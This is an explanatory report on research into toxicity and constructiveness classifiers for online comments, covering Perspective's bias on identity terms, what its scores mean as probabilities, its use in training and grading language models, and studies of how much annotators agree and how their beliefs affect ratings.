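Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to find out why toxic posts hold attention. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments underneath, an increase of 18%. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in future, and there were signs that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. There was no such difference for a post with swearing, which people found more entertaining than a milder version.

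More engagement therefore does not mean people are better off. Someone may hate seeing a toxic post and still be unable to resist reading the replies. The results also suggest that hatred and swearing affect readers differently, although one toxicity score covers both.

### "I am a gay man"

Early versions of the toxicity model gave high scores to harmless sentences that mentioned certain groups. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, give the example "I am a gay man". Slides on the website of Data Council, a conference organiser, include "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which scored 0.82, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam", which scored 0.46.

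Dixon and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, traced the error to the selection of training comments from Wikipedia. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the same share of training comments was toxic, then roughly 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). The training data had too few harmless uses of the word for the model to learn that the word alone does not make a comment toxic.

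The model would have made this mistake even if the annotators had judged every one of those comments correctly, so more careful or more varied annotators would not have prevented it. Borkan and colleagues also list annotators' own prejudices as a possible source of such errors, but the skewed examples are enough to produce them.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages to the 127,820 training comments to correct the imbalance. They took these from Wikipedia articles, choosing ones that contained the words most overrepresented in toxic comments. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. In a check of 1,000 article passages, 99.5% were harmless.

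They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". For each term, they measured how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up the gaps:

sum over all terms of |overall false positive rate − false positive rate for the term|

The total fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding 4,620 random passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement did not come simply from more data. The model's accuracy on ordinary Wikipedia comments barely changed.

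Borkan and colleagues later compared the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which included this correction. One measure was how often a harmless sentence containing a term scored lower than a toxic sentence without the term, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Term | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexual | 43% | 91% |
| Gay | 57% | 84% |
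| Lesbian | 67% | 98% |
| Transgender | 93% | 99% |

This is a large improvement, but scores for harmless sentences were still too high. In the sixth version, a harmless sentence containing "gay" scored higher than a harmless sentence without the word about 97% of the time. The people running a site with a high threshold might never notice, but on a site that ranked comments from least to most toxic, harmless comments about gay people would still appear further down.

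The correction also worked less well on real comments. Among Civil Comments shorter than 100 characters, the sixth version did better for most groups, but not for comments that mentioned Black or Asian people. Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups. In the Wikipedia data, "black" had appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, so a search for overrepresented words was unlikely to find it. Across comments of all lengths, little changed, though longer comments had shown less bias to begin with.

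Any new collection of real comments is likely to bring the imbalance back. In the Civil Comments data, 28% of comments that mentioned homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. People attack some groups more than others, and a model can learn that pattern accurately and still misjudge a particular gay man's comment.

Balancing individual words cannot solve every problem of this kind, because a harmless comment sometimes repeats abusive language, as when someone quotes hate speech to denounce it. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes an outside audit that tested Perspective on such statements. Perspective classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of them correctly. It also produced false positives on African American English.

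On a site that removes comments above a threshold, errors on identity terms make it harder for people to discuss being gay. Dixon and colleagues point out that the errors can have the opposite effect if moderators review the highest-scoring comments first, because harmless comments containing "gay" then get approved sooner than others.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Coral, a comment system used by news organisations, let each site set a toxicity threshold for Perspective's scores, with 0.8 as the default. Coral's guide described the score as a guess at the probability that a comment is abusive or toxic. A moderator could easily conclude that four out of five comments scoring 0.8 are toxic.

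On most sites that would be far too high. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 0.8 is a true probability in that dataset, so that it has four toxic comments with this score for every harmless one. Because the dataset contains equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, a toxic comment must be four times as likely as a harmless one to receive the score.

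Now take a site where 5% of comments are toxic, which means 19 harmless comments for every toxic one. A toxic comment is still four times as likely as a harmless one to score 0.8, so there are four toxic comments with that score for every 19 harmless ones. The chance that a comment with that score is toxic is therefore 4/23, or about 17%.

In general, if s is the score and r is the share of the site's comments that are toxic:

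chance that the comment is toxic = s × r ÷ [s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − r)]

| Share of the site's comments that are toxic | Score 0.8 | Score 0.95 | Score 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 8% | 26% | 62% | 90% |
| 5% | 17% | 50% | 84% |
| 1% | 4% | 16% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that the site's toxic comments resemble the toxic comments in Jigsaw's dataset, and that its harmless comments resemble the harmless ones there. Each percentage applies only to comments with exactly that score. A threshold of 0.8 also catches comments at 0.95 and 0.99, so more than 17% of the comments it catches would be toxic. But most comments just above the threshold would still be harmless, so a site that removed them automatically would make many mistakes.

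Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. When Perspective scored content as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed that it was. Whether a person agrees depends partly on their beliefs and experience.

Normalising the scores does not change their order, so it makes no difference to a site that only sorts its moderation queue. A site that uses a threshold could check it by having moderators read a few hundred of the site's own comments that score near that threshold.

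### Changes without notice

Even a carefully chosen threshold could stop working, because Jigsaw retrained the model without offering numbered versions that users could select. It announced changes in an online group, but said it could not announce every update there. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings. Around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

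Retraining made sense because people invent new slurs and coded insults, and the new scores may have been better. But a newspaper that kept the same threshold after the model was retrained could have seen its moderation queue shrink sharply while its readers wrote exactly as before. A researcher comparing comments from two years could have mistaken the effect of retraining for a change in how civil people were.

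The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text (about 90 words of English), a limit missing from its published documentation. Nearly half of the *Times*'s Picks in 2019 were at least that long. An insult after that point would have had no effect on a comment's score.

Perspective's performance also varied by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. The study may have tested Perspective before it properly supported Hindi, since in February 2021 Jigsaw listed only English, Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese as available. Another study found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Lack of support does not explain that result, because German was on the list.

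### Filtering and grading language models

Around 2021, Jigsaw's engineers noticed sudden jumps in requests. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reports that AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, needed to know how toxic their models' output was. Perspective's lead engineer, Lucy Vasserman, recalled requests to score millions or billions of pieces of text within a day or a week.

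Researchers used it in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues classified 241 papers that used or studied Perspective:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing it with other toxicity or hate-speech classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering text used to train language models | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective itself | 18 |

Developers filter training text by scoring it with Perspective and discarding whatever scores too high. They often use RealToxicityPrompts to evaluate a finished model. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, Perspective scores them, and the researchers average the results over all the prompts.

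Hartmann and colleagues object to using Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to grade the model. Suppose Perspective flags harmless sentences about a gay film festival as toxic. The filter removes many of those sentences, so the model learns less about the subject. Perspective then gives a better score to a model that avoids the festival than to one that writes about it. The developers see a good result and have no reason to look for the error.

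Hartmann and colleagues support this argument mainly with examples from earlier research and did not measure how much the double use distorted results. The basic objection is still sound, because checking a filter requires an independent standard, such as fresh human judgements.

### Openness, accuracy and closure

Jigsaw published much of the evidence against Perspective. Its staff documented the "I am a gay man" error, explained the cause and released the data that others needed to check the correction. Jigsaw then ran a public competition to reduce the bias. It also released individual annotators' judgements for Civil Comments, which let outsiders study how annotators disagreed about each label. Hartmann and colleagues call this openness rare among commercial providers and warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than systems that outsiders cannot inspect.

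Perspective also did better than many of the alternatives. On a dataset designed to represent a single day on Twitter, it was very poor at finding hate speech, but it still outperformed the models that academic researchers had built for the purpose, even though Jigsaw had designed Perspective's main score for toxicity in general. For a small newspaper with no engineers, the realistic choice was often between Perspective, a list of banned words and no comment section.

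Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another service. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and have published the scores. After the closure, researchers will be able to compare new classifiers with these scores but not run Perspective on new comments. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines.

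Some sites will replace Perspective with language models that follow the sites' own written rules. Others may choose Detoxify, the classifier from the browser experiment, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most used open alternative. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Its developers trained it on the data from Jigsaw's competitions, so sites that use it will keep applying the judgements of Jigsaw's crowd workers after Perspective has gone.

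## Labelling constructive comments: which judgements annotators share

Perspective and the classifiers trained on its data detect toxic comments. A site that removes them all may still have hundreds like "Another wonderful read!", and a toxicity score doesn't help separate those from the few that add something. Since 2017 several research groups have instead collected labels for good comments, which they usually call "constructive". The groups define the word differently, and how much annotators agree on it depends a good deal on how the researchers ask the question.

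### Yahoo News: good conversations

The Yahoo News Annotated Comments Corpus contains about 9,200 labelled comments in 2,400 threads, most of them from April 2016. In *Finding Good Conversations Online*, Napoles, Tetreault and colleagues (2017) applied the label "constructive" to whole threads because they were looking for good conversations. A constructive thread has a clear exchange of ideas, opinions or information between participants who are at least somewhat respectful, even if they disagree throughout.

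Other labels describe single comments. Annotators judged whether a comment agreed with another commenter, whom it addressed, whether it was persuasive, whether its sentiment was positive or negative, and whether it was on topic. They could choose one or more of "controversial", "funny", "informative", "mean", "sarcastic" and "sympathetic" for its tone, so sarcasm has no agreement figure of its own.

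Three people judged each thread. Some were professional editors, who had two training sessions and a 2,000-word guide. Others were untrained crowd workers, who labelled only the threads. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judgement | Trained editors | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Comment: topic | 0.82 | – |
| Comment: agreement with another commenter | 0.80 | – |
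| Comment: audience | 0.74 | – |
| Comment: tone | 0.63 | – |
| Comment: sentiment | 0.50 | – |
| Comment: persuasiveness | 0.48 | – |
| Thread: type, such as argumentative or off-topic | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Thread: agreement among participants | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Thread: constructive | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The editors agreed well on questions they could settle by rereading the thread, such as whom a comment answers. They agreed much less on whether a comment was persuasive, which presumably depends on the reader. It was also harder to judge whether the people in a thread agreed than whether a single comment expressed agreement, since annotators had to sum up several people's positions and decide whether they converged.

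Napoles and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are reliable enough for thread labels, but that seems too generous for "constructive". Crowd workers and trained editors judged the same 300 threads, and the two groups' majority labels for "constructive" matched on only 61%. About half of the Yahoo threads were constructive, so about 50% would have matched by chance. With labels split that evenly, an alpha of 0.5 means that two people from the same group agree on about 75% of threads. The two majorities therefore matched less often than two individuals from one group normally would. Excluding the 8% of threads where one group or the other had no majority would raise the match to at most about 66%. Training seems to have given the editors a somewhat different idea of what "constructive" means.

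Three of the researchers, Napoles, Pappu and Tetreault, then trained classifiers on these labels. *Automatically Identifying Good Conversations Online (Yes, They Do Exist!)* (2017) reports a best F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.42 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of a classifier's picks that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The words "jews", "heterosexual", "grief" and "deporting" were among those that counted most against a thread, while "playlist" and "unattractive" counted strongly in its favour. Some of these weights are surely accidents, because the data had 21,000 word counts and about 2,100 training threads. But a site that used such a model to promote good conversations could push down a sensible discussion of antisemitism, much as early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing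 "gay".

### A definition from a survey, then a checklist

A group at Simon Fraser University (SFU) in Canada asked 100 people online what "constructive" means in news comments. *The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus* (Kolhatkar, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses their answers to define a constructive comment as one that is relevant to the article, tries to create a civil dialogue rather than merely provoke an emotional response, and typically makes specific points with evidence. Crowd workers applied this definition to 1,121 comments on ten opinion articles in *The Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.49.

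The group then worked with Jigsaw on a larger collection from the same newspaper, the Constructive Comments Corpus, which has 12,000 comments, each labelled by three to five annotators. *Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) defines constructive comments as high-quality comments that contribute to the conversation. Before giving an overall verdict, annotators had to go through a checklist of positive traits (offering a solution, addressing specific points, giving evidence, telling a personal story or encouraging dialogue) and negative ones (being irrelevant, disrespectful, unsubstantial, sarcastic or provocative).

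This time alpha was 0.71, and the annotators were unanimous on two-thirds of the comments. The checklist probably helped by making everybody consider the same things. But the researchers also used only experienced crowd workers with good records, and they have no comparison to separate the two effects.

They estimated how much each checklist item affected the verdict, on a common scale. Being unsubstantial lowered it most (−1.17), followed by being irrelevant (−0.84). Encouraging dialogue (+0.77) and offering a solution (+0.74) raised it most. Disrespect (−0.39) counted a third as much as lack of substance. The bridge comment might well be labelled constructive, because its specific complaint and personal experience could offset the insult.

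A professional moderator judged 100 of the comments and agreed with the crowd on 87. Where they differed, the crowd had usually been more generous. For instance, the crowd accepted a one-line comment saying that any kind of segregation is abhorrent, but the moderator objected that it was short, offered no solution and left no room for other views. In the earlier corpus, a professional moderator had agreed with the crowd on 78% of 222 comments, and in 45 of the 49 disagreements the crowd had again called the comment constructive. The researchers had left out comments on which the crowd itself was badly split, so 78% is probably too high for the corpus as a whole.

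### Is "constructive" just another word for "I agree"?

Annotators might call a comment constructive because they share its opinion. The workers who labelled the 2020 corpus also recorded whether they agreed with each comment, and the correlation between their answers on agreement and constructiveness was 0.56.

To test how much annotators' own opinions affected their judgements, Kolhatkar and colleagues took comments that at least one annotator agreed with and at least one disagreed with, and picked one annotator from each side. The two gave the same verdict on constructiveness 81% of the time, with an alpha of 0.57. People can evidently recognise a constructive comment even when they reject its opinion. Bias may also explain only part of the correlation between agreeing with a comment and calling it constructive, since a well-argued comment can persuade a reader.

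But 0.57 is lower than the 0.71 for the whole corpus, and the paper does not report which way the other 19% of pairs split. If the supporter was nearly always the one who called the comment constructive, opinion was affecting the labels. If the split went equally in both directions, the comments were probably hard to judge.

### Constructive and toxic at once

A *Globe and Mail* reader commenting on Hillary Clinton's 2016 defeat called Donald Trump a "misogynist, racist buffoon" and Clinton craven, then argued that next time her party should choose a woman who outshines her male opponent. All three annotators found the comment toxic, and two also found it constructive. The moderator judged it both toxic and constructive.

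Constructive comments are fairly often toxic if "toxic" includes mild cases. In the 2019 corpus, annotators found 18% of the constructive comments at least mildly toxic, compared with 21% of the others. In the 2020 corpus, constructiveness had almost no correlation with Perspective's toxicity score (−0.02). Both papers conclude that the two properties are independent.

Serious toxicity was less common in constructive comments. In the 2019 figures, about 11 of 603 constructive comments (1.8%) were "toxic" or "very toxic", compared with about 31 of 518 others (6%), a gap that chance would rarely produce. Kolhatkar and colleagues point out that the newspaper had already removed the worst abuse before the researchers collected any comments. However, the data do support the conclusion that mild rudeness is a poor guide to whether a comment is worth reading.

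Some later definitions rule out part of this overlap. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024) defines Jigsaw's "constructive" attribute as requiring specific or well-reasoned points "without disrespect or provocation". The bridge comment would fail this definition because of one word. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, define the word differently. Their constructive comments discourage hostility, side with its victims or give reasoned criticism, and may also be hateful. A site choosing a "constructiveness" classifier would need to check which of these properties the classifier detects.

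### Longer comments look better

In the 2020 corpus, the correlation between a comment's length and its label was 0.65. A classifier that used only four measures, such as the number of words and the average sentence length, had an F1 of 0.93, the same as the best neural networks, which processed the full text. A high score on this corpus therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything beyond length.

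The models' mistakes are more informative. If a model relies too much on length, the comments it wrongly accepts will be longer than those it wrongly rejects.

| Model | Score (F1) | Average length, wrongly accepted | Average length, wrongly turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 0.91 | 63 words | 42 words |
| biLSTM, a neural network that processes words in sequence | 0.93 | 69 words | 45 words |
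| BERT, a pretrained language model | 0.93 | 49 words | 37 words |
| CNN, a neural network that detects short phrases | 0.92 | 59 words | 49 words |

Kolhatkar and colleagues recommend the last of these because its errors depend least on length. In their abstract, they call the best models effective regardless of length, which is a little optimistic, since all four err in the same direction.

Length is a reasonable signal of constructiveness, because reasons and evidence take up space. But if a site ranks comments with a model that relies on length, commenters who notice can move up the page just by writing more. The model will also promote long rants and bury one-line corrections of factual errors. In the 2019 *Globe and Mail* data, constructive comments averaged 100 words and the others 24, so such a model would almost certainly reject the 18-word bridge comment, despite the bus journey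 it mentions. It would also favour people who write easily, much as moderators at *The New York Times* do.

### The shortcut: *New York Times* Picks against Yahoo

Before the larger corpus existed, there were too few labelled comments to train on. In *Using New York Times Picks to Identify Constructive Comments*, Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017) instead used 15,079 *New York Times* Picks as good examples and, as bad ones, 15,950 comments from Yahoo threads that annotators had called non-constructive. Their best classifier scored an F1 of 0.84 on the 1,121 *Globe and Mail* comments.

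All the good examples came from one site and all the bad ones from another. A model could therefore do well in training by learning to tell *Times* readers from Yahoo readers, using differences in spelling, subject or punctuation that have nothing to do with constructiveness. Picks also averaged 132 words, compared with 47 for the Yahoo comments.

Testing on a third newspaper was a good precaution because every test comment came from the same site, so recognising the site could not help directly. A difference between the two training sites would still help if it also separated good from bad comments at *The Globe and Mail*, and length did. Length measures alone scored 0.79, slightly below the best result. The best classifier did not use them, but it did use a readability score and the number of names in a comment, and longer comments have more room for names.

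Training only on Yahoo comments, good and bad, lowered the score to 0.71. Kolhatkar and Taboada take this as evidence that Picks are better examples. That may be true, since the Yahoo labels describe whole threads, and a good thread can contain a useless comment. But we would also expect the drop if the earlier success came partly from differences between the sites. The 2020 paper acknowledges that taking good and bad examples from different sources is "never ideal". Its simplest type of model scored 0.87 on nearly the same test after training on 9,600 properly labelled comments, less than a third as much training data.

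### Yahoo Japan: labels for ranking

*Dataset Creation for Ranking Constructive News Comments* (Fujita, Kobayashi and Okumura, 2019) scored comments from Yahoo's Japanese news site by the number of crowd workers who called them constructive, because a yes-or-no label isn't enough to put 200 comments in order. Ten workers judged each of 80,000 training comments, and 40 judged each of 42,436 test comments.

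Workers saw five comments on an article and selected all the constructive ones. A comment had to be related to the article and not unpleasant or slanderous. It also had to do at least one of the following: try to start a discussion, rest on facts or reasons, offer a new idea or solution, or describe a rare experience. Under an article about letting 18-year-olds drink and smoke, a comment that called for a society without drinking or smoking, because both harm health or cause accidents, got nine votes out of ten, while one that called smokers fools got none. Because the scheme excludes unpleasant comments, anyone who found "idiot" unpleasant would have to reject the bridge comment whatever its other merits.

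The researchers chose yes-or-no questions because they expected workers to find it harder to give marks or compare comments. They also expected workers to disagree, and used the disagreements to make the score finer. They therefore measured how consistently workers ranked one comment above another, rather than calculating alpha on the raw answers. The results were 0.53 and 0.55 in the two halves of the training data.

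They measured each ranking with a standard formula:

NDCG@k = Z × sum over positions i = 1 to k of [rᵢ ÷ log₂(i + 1)]

Here rᵢ is the score of the comment in position i, and Z is a constant that gives the best possible order a value of 1. Dividing by the logarithm gives less credit for good comments lower down. A comment in tenth place counts for 29% of what it would in first.

| Order of comments | NDCG@10 | Share of the true top ten found |
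|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.29 | 6.5% |
| Readers' likes and dislikes | 0.35 | 8.7% |
| Longest first | 0.68 | 30.0% |
| Model trained on the labels | 0.78 | 42.2% |

In a separate check on 10,000 comments, readers' votes had practically no correlation with the constructiveness score. Napoles and colleagues had found much the same on Yahoo's American site. Ranking comments by length achieved most of the trained model's improvement over a random order, but here, unlike in the Canadian corpus, the model was clearly better than length alone.

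### When moderators and the crowd judge the same comments

The professional moderators who checked the Canadian labels judged a few hundred comments in total. *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, 2021) covers 85,000 comments from a German newspaper, the *Rheinische Post*. It compares the newspaper moderators' decisions with those of five crowd workers per comment, who judged whether it was fit to publish. The decisions concerned abuse rather than constructiveness, but this dataset shows more clearly than any other here how far a newsroom's standard can differ from a crowd's.

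| | Crowd majority rejected | Crowd majority accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators rejected | 1,516 | 5,625 |
| Moderators accepted | 3,000 | 74,859 |

These counts come from a chart in the paper. The text describes one bar, 28,833, as the number of comments that exactly one worker rejected, but the numbers add up only if the bar counts comments that at least one worker rejected.

Moderators and the crowd majority differed on only about 10% of comments, but the majority would have rejected just 21% of the 7,141 comments that moderators had blocked. None of the five workers objected to 2,507 of these blocked comments. Chance-corrected agreement between the moderators and the majority was about 0.21. Agreement among the workers was also low, with an alpha of 0.19.

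The sample included all the blocked comments of up to 500 characters but only some of the published ones, so these percentages do not describe the newspaper's whole comment section. They also do not show who was right. Assenmacher and colleagues suggest that moderators use information that is not in the comment, such as which accounts have caused trouble before.

The models predicted the crowd's decisions better than the moderators'. The best model scored a rejected comment above an accepted one in 91% of pairs when trained on the crowd's majority decisions, and in 79% when trained on the moderators' decisions. Comments that three out of five crowd members reject are probably the blatant ones, which any model can find. If a developer who wanted to help this newspaper's moderators chose the model with the higher figure, it would reproduce the crowd's judgement instead of theirs.

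### Comparing agreement

The comparison includes three more sets of figures. Dencker and colleagues used trained students to label social media posts in English and Danish. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) lists alphas for politeness, offensiveness and toxicity. The toxicity figure comes from the large survey by Kumar and colleagues. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) compares crowd workers who labelled comments alone with trained annotators who met every week to discuss difficult cases.

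| Judgement | Alpha | Data and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | 0.82 | Yahoo, editors |
| Agrees with another commenter | 0.80 | Yahoo, editors |
| | 0.50, 0.55 | English and Danish posts, students |
| Constructive | 0.71 | *Globe and Mail* 2020, crowd with checklist |
| | 0.53, 0.55 | Yahoo Japan, crowd, pairs of comments |
| | 0.49 | *Globe and Mail* 2019, crowd |
| | 0.48, 0.52 | Yahoo threads, editors and crowd |
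| | 0.45, 0.36 | English and Danish posts, students |
| | 0.31, 0.44 | Jigsaw, crowd working alone and trained group |
| Tone | 0.63 | Yahoo, editors |
| Persuasive | 0.48 | Yahoo, editors |
| Hateful | 0.46, 0.58 | English and Danish posts, students |
| Personal attack | 0.45 | Wikipedia, crowd |
| Polite | 0.44 | Xu and colleagues |
| Offensive | 0.29 | Xu and colleagues |
| Toxic | 0.59 | Jigsaw's 2017 toxicity labels |
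| | 0.27 | Kumar and colleagues' survey |
| | 0.18 | *Globe and Mail* 2019, crowd, four levels |
| Unfit to publish | 0.19 | *Rheinische Post*, crowd |

Agreement on "constructive" ranges from 0.31 to 0.71 across these studies, and agreement on "toxic" from 0.18 to 0.59, so a study's design matters at least as much as the property it measures. The figures are therefore not a reliable ranking of topic, constructiveness and toxicity by how much people agree about them. Comparisons within one dataset are safer. Yahoo's editors agreed more about topic than about persuasiveness. The students who labelled English posts agreed about equally on "constructive" and "hateful", and in Danish they agreed more on "hateful". There is no good evidence here that people share a clearer idea of good comments than of bad ones.

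Several differences in design affect the figures:

- **How common the property is.** In a sample of the 2019 *Globe and Mail* labels, annotators agreed on toxicity 82% of the time, yet alpha for the full set was 0.18, because most comments were not toxic. The 2020 corpus split almost evenly into constructive and non-constructive, which favours a high alpha.
- **How many answers there were.** Toxicity in the 2019 data had four levels, and the calculation apparently treated "mildly toxic" against "toxic" as a complete disagreement.
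- **What the annotators judged.** A thread, a single comment and a pair of comments are different tasks, even under the same name.
- **Who was allowed to continue.** Most crowd projects removed workers who failed test questions written by the researchers, which removes some disagreement along with the carelessness.

Discussion also raises agreement. In the comparison by Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, alpha for "curiosity" was 0.19 among isolated workers and 0.63 in the group that met. However, the two groups labelled different comments, and a model had selected the second group's comments to contain more of the qualities being labelled. People who meet every week may also pick up the same labelling habits, good or bad.

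Dropping difficult comments also makes a classifier look better. Dencker and colleagues excluded English posts on which the annotators split three ways, leaving 5,199 of 5,839. Their classifier's average F1 of 0.82 is therefore little evidence of how well it handles the posts on which people differed most.

A low alpha does show that one person's label is a poor guide to what the next person would say. It does not follow that an average over many people is unreliable. If the annotators all come from the same pool and judge independently, a standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the approximate correlation between the averages of two separate groups of n people:

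n × alpha ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × alpha]

With an alpha of 0.27, as in the toxicity survey, ratings from two groups of five annotators would correlate at about 0.65, and ratings from two groups of 40 at about 0.94. Enough annotators can produce a stable ranking even when individuals often disagree on the question. But the ranking is stable only for the pool those annotators came from, and 40 people recruited elsewhere could produce an equally stable ranking in a different order.

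## Annotators' beliefs and their ratings of offence

The difference between two annotator pools' ratings depends on why people disagree. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) divides each person's rating into the overall average, a shift shared by people with the same social profile, and a remainder specific to that person. Suppose the bridge comment's average offensiveness rating is 2 out of 5 among all annotators and 2.3 among very religious ones. If one very religious annotator gives it 4, the shared shift is 0.3 and the personal remainder is 1.7. A site can change the effect of shared shifts by recruiting a different mix of annotators, but it can average out personal remainders only by collecting more ratings.

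Researchers disagree about how large the shared shifts are. Much of the argument goes back to two experiments in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021).

### 641 people rate 15 posts

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 641 American crowd workers. 85% were white and 13% Black, while 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. They all rated the same 15 social media posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were ordinary posts in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed family of dialects spoken mainly by Black Americans. The last five contained swearing but insulted no group, such as a complaint about mosquito bites.

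Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was, without being given a definition of either word. They then answered questionnaires about seven attitudes. The scale for racist beliefs included a question about whether minorities had become too demanding about equal rights. The traditionalism scale measured how much participants valued customs, obedience and respect for elders, and another scale measured support for people's freedom to say offensive things.

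The table gives the correlation between each attitude and a person's average rating of the five posts of each kind. A dash means the researchers found no clear link.

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | AAE posts: racist | Swearing: offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
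| Support for offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (not quite significant) | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Insistence on correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with an attitude. Racist beliefs account for 26% of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, a large share for a short questionnaire. Traditionalism accounts for 6% of the variation in ratings of swearing. For AAE posts, racist beliefs account for less than 1% of the variation in racism ratings, and no attitude was clearly linked to how offensive people found the posts.

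The paper's abstract mentions the results for anti-Black and AAE posts in one sentence, so a reader could easily think they were similar in size. The researchers had expected white annotators to find the AAE posts more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. Annotators also rated AAE posts as slightly more racist than posts with swearing. This held for white annotators and for liberals, but not for Black annotators or conservatives.

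Most participants scored low on the scale of racist beliefs, and the anti-Black posts got high ratings overall, with 3.85 out of 5 from Black annotators and 3.59 from white ones. So even the large correlation does not mean that people with racist beliefs thought the posts harmless. The gap between Black and white annotators is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.1 in this sample, so annotators' beliefs mattered far more than their race.

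The experiment cannot separate the effects of the annotators' beliefs, because racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics and at −0.71 with the belief that hate speech does harm.

### 173 people rate 571 posts

The second experiment was closer to the way developers usually collect labels. A pool of 173 annotators rated 571 posts. About six of them rated each post, typically two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. To keep the task short, Sap and colleagues measured each attitude with a single question.

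Annotators with racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive (−0.13) and less racist (−0.19). These are regression coefficients, so their sizes cannot be compared directly with the correlations above. We would expect weaker links here anyway, because one question measures an attitude less precisely than a full scale, and one rating is noisier than an average of five. The first experiment is better for estimating how far people's general standards differ, and the second for estimating how much an annotator's beliefs affect a single label.

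Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21) than liberals did. Traditionalists also found them more offensive (0.14), while supporters of offensive speech rated them as more racist (0.22). The first experiment's clearest AAE result, a link between racist beliefs and racism ratings, did not reappear. Racist beliefs were instead linked to offensiveness ratings (0.13), but that link fell just short of significance.

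The AAE posts also differed from those in the first experiment, because a program had selected them by their vocabulary and many contained swearing or slurs. The largest political difference (0.47) was in ratings of posts with a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Conservatives rated these posts as more racist. Some of the apparent reaction to dialect may therefore be a reaction to particular words. Annotators' race and gender had no clear effect on their ratings of any kind of post in this experiment.

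### Whose ratings do Perspective's scores match?

Sap and colleagues then examined which annotators' judgements Perspective's scores most resemble. They scored the 571 posts with Perspective in October 2021. For each attitude, they split the annotators into those above and below the average to compare how closely the scores tracked each group's ratings.

For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs and at 0.17 with everyone else's. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05). There was no clear difference for offensiveness ratings, which are closer to what Perspective predicts.

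For AAE posts, Perspective's scores tracked white annotators' racism ratings slightly better than Black annotators', but this gap (0.08) was also not significant (p = 0.07). The gaps were clearer for people who insisted on correct English (0.14) and for traditionalists (0.10). The largest gap was between women and men (0.22), with the scores tracking women's ratings more closely.

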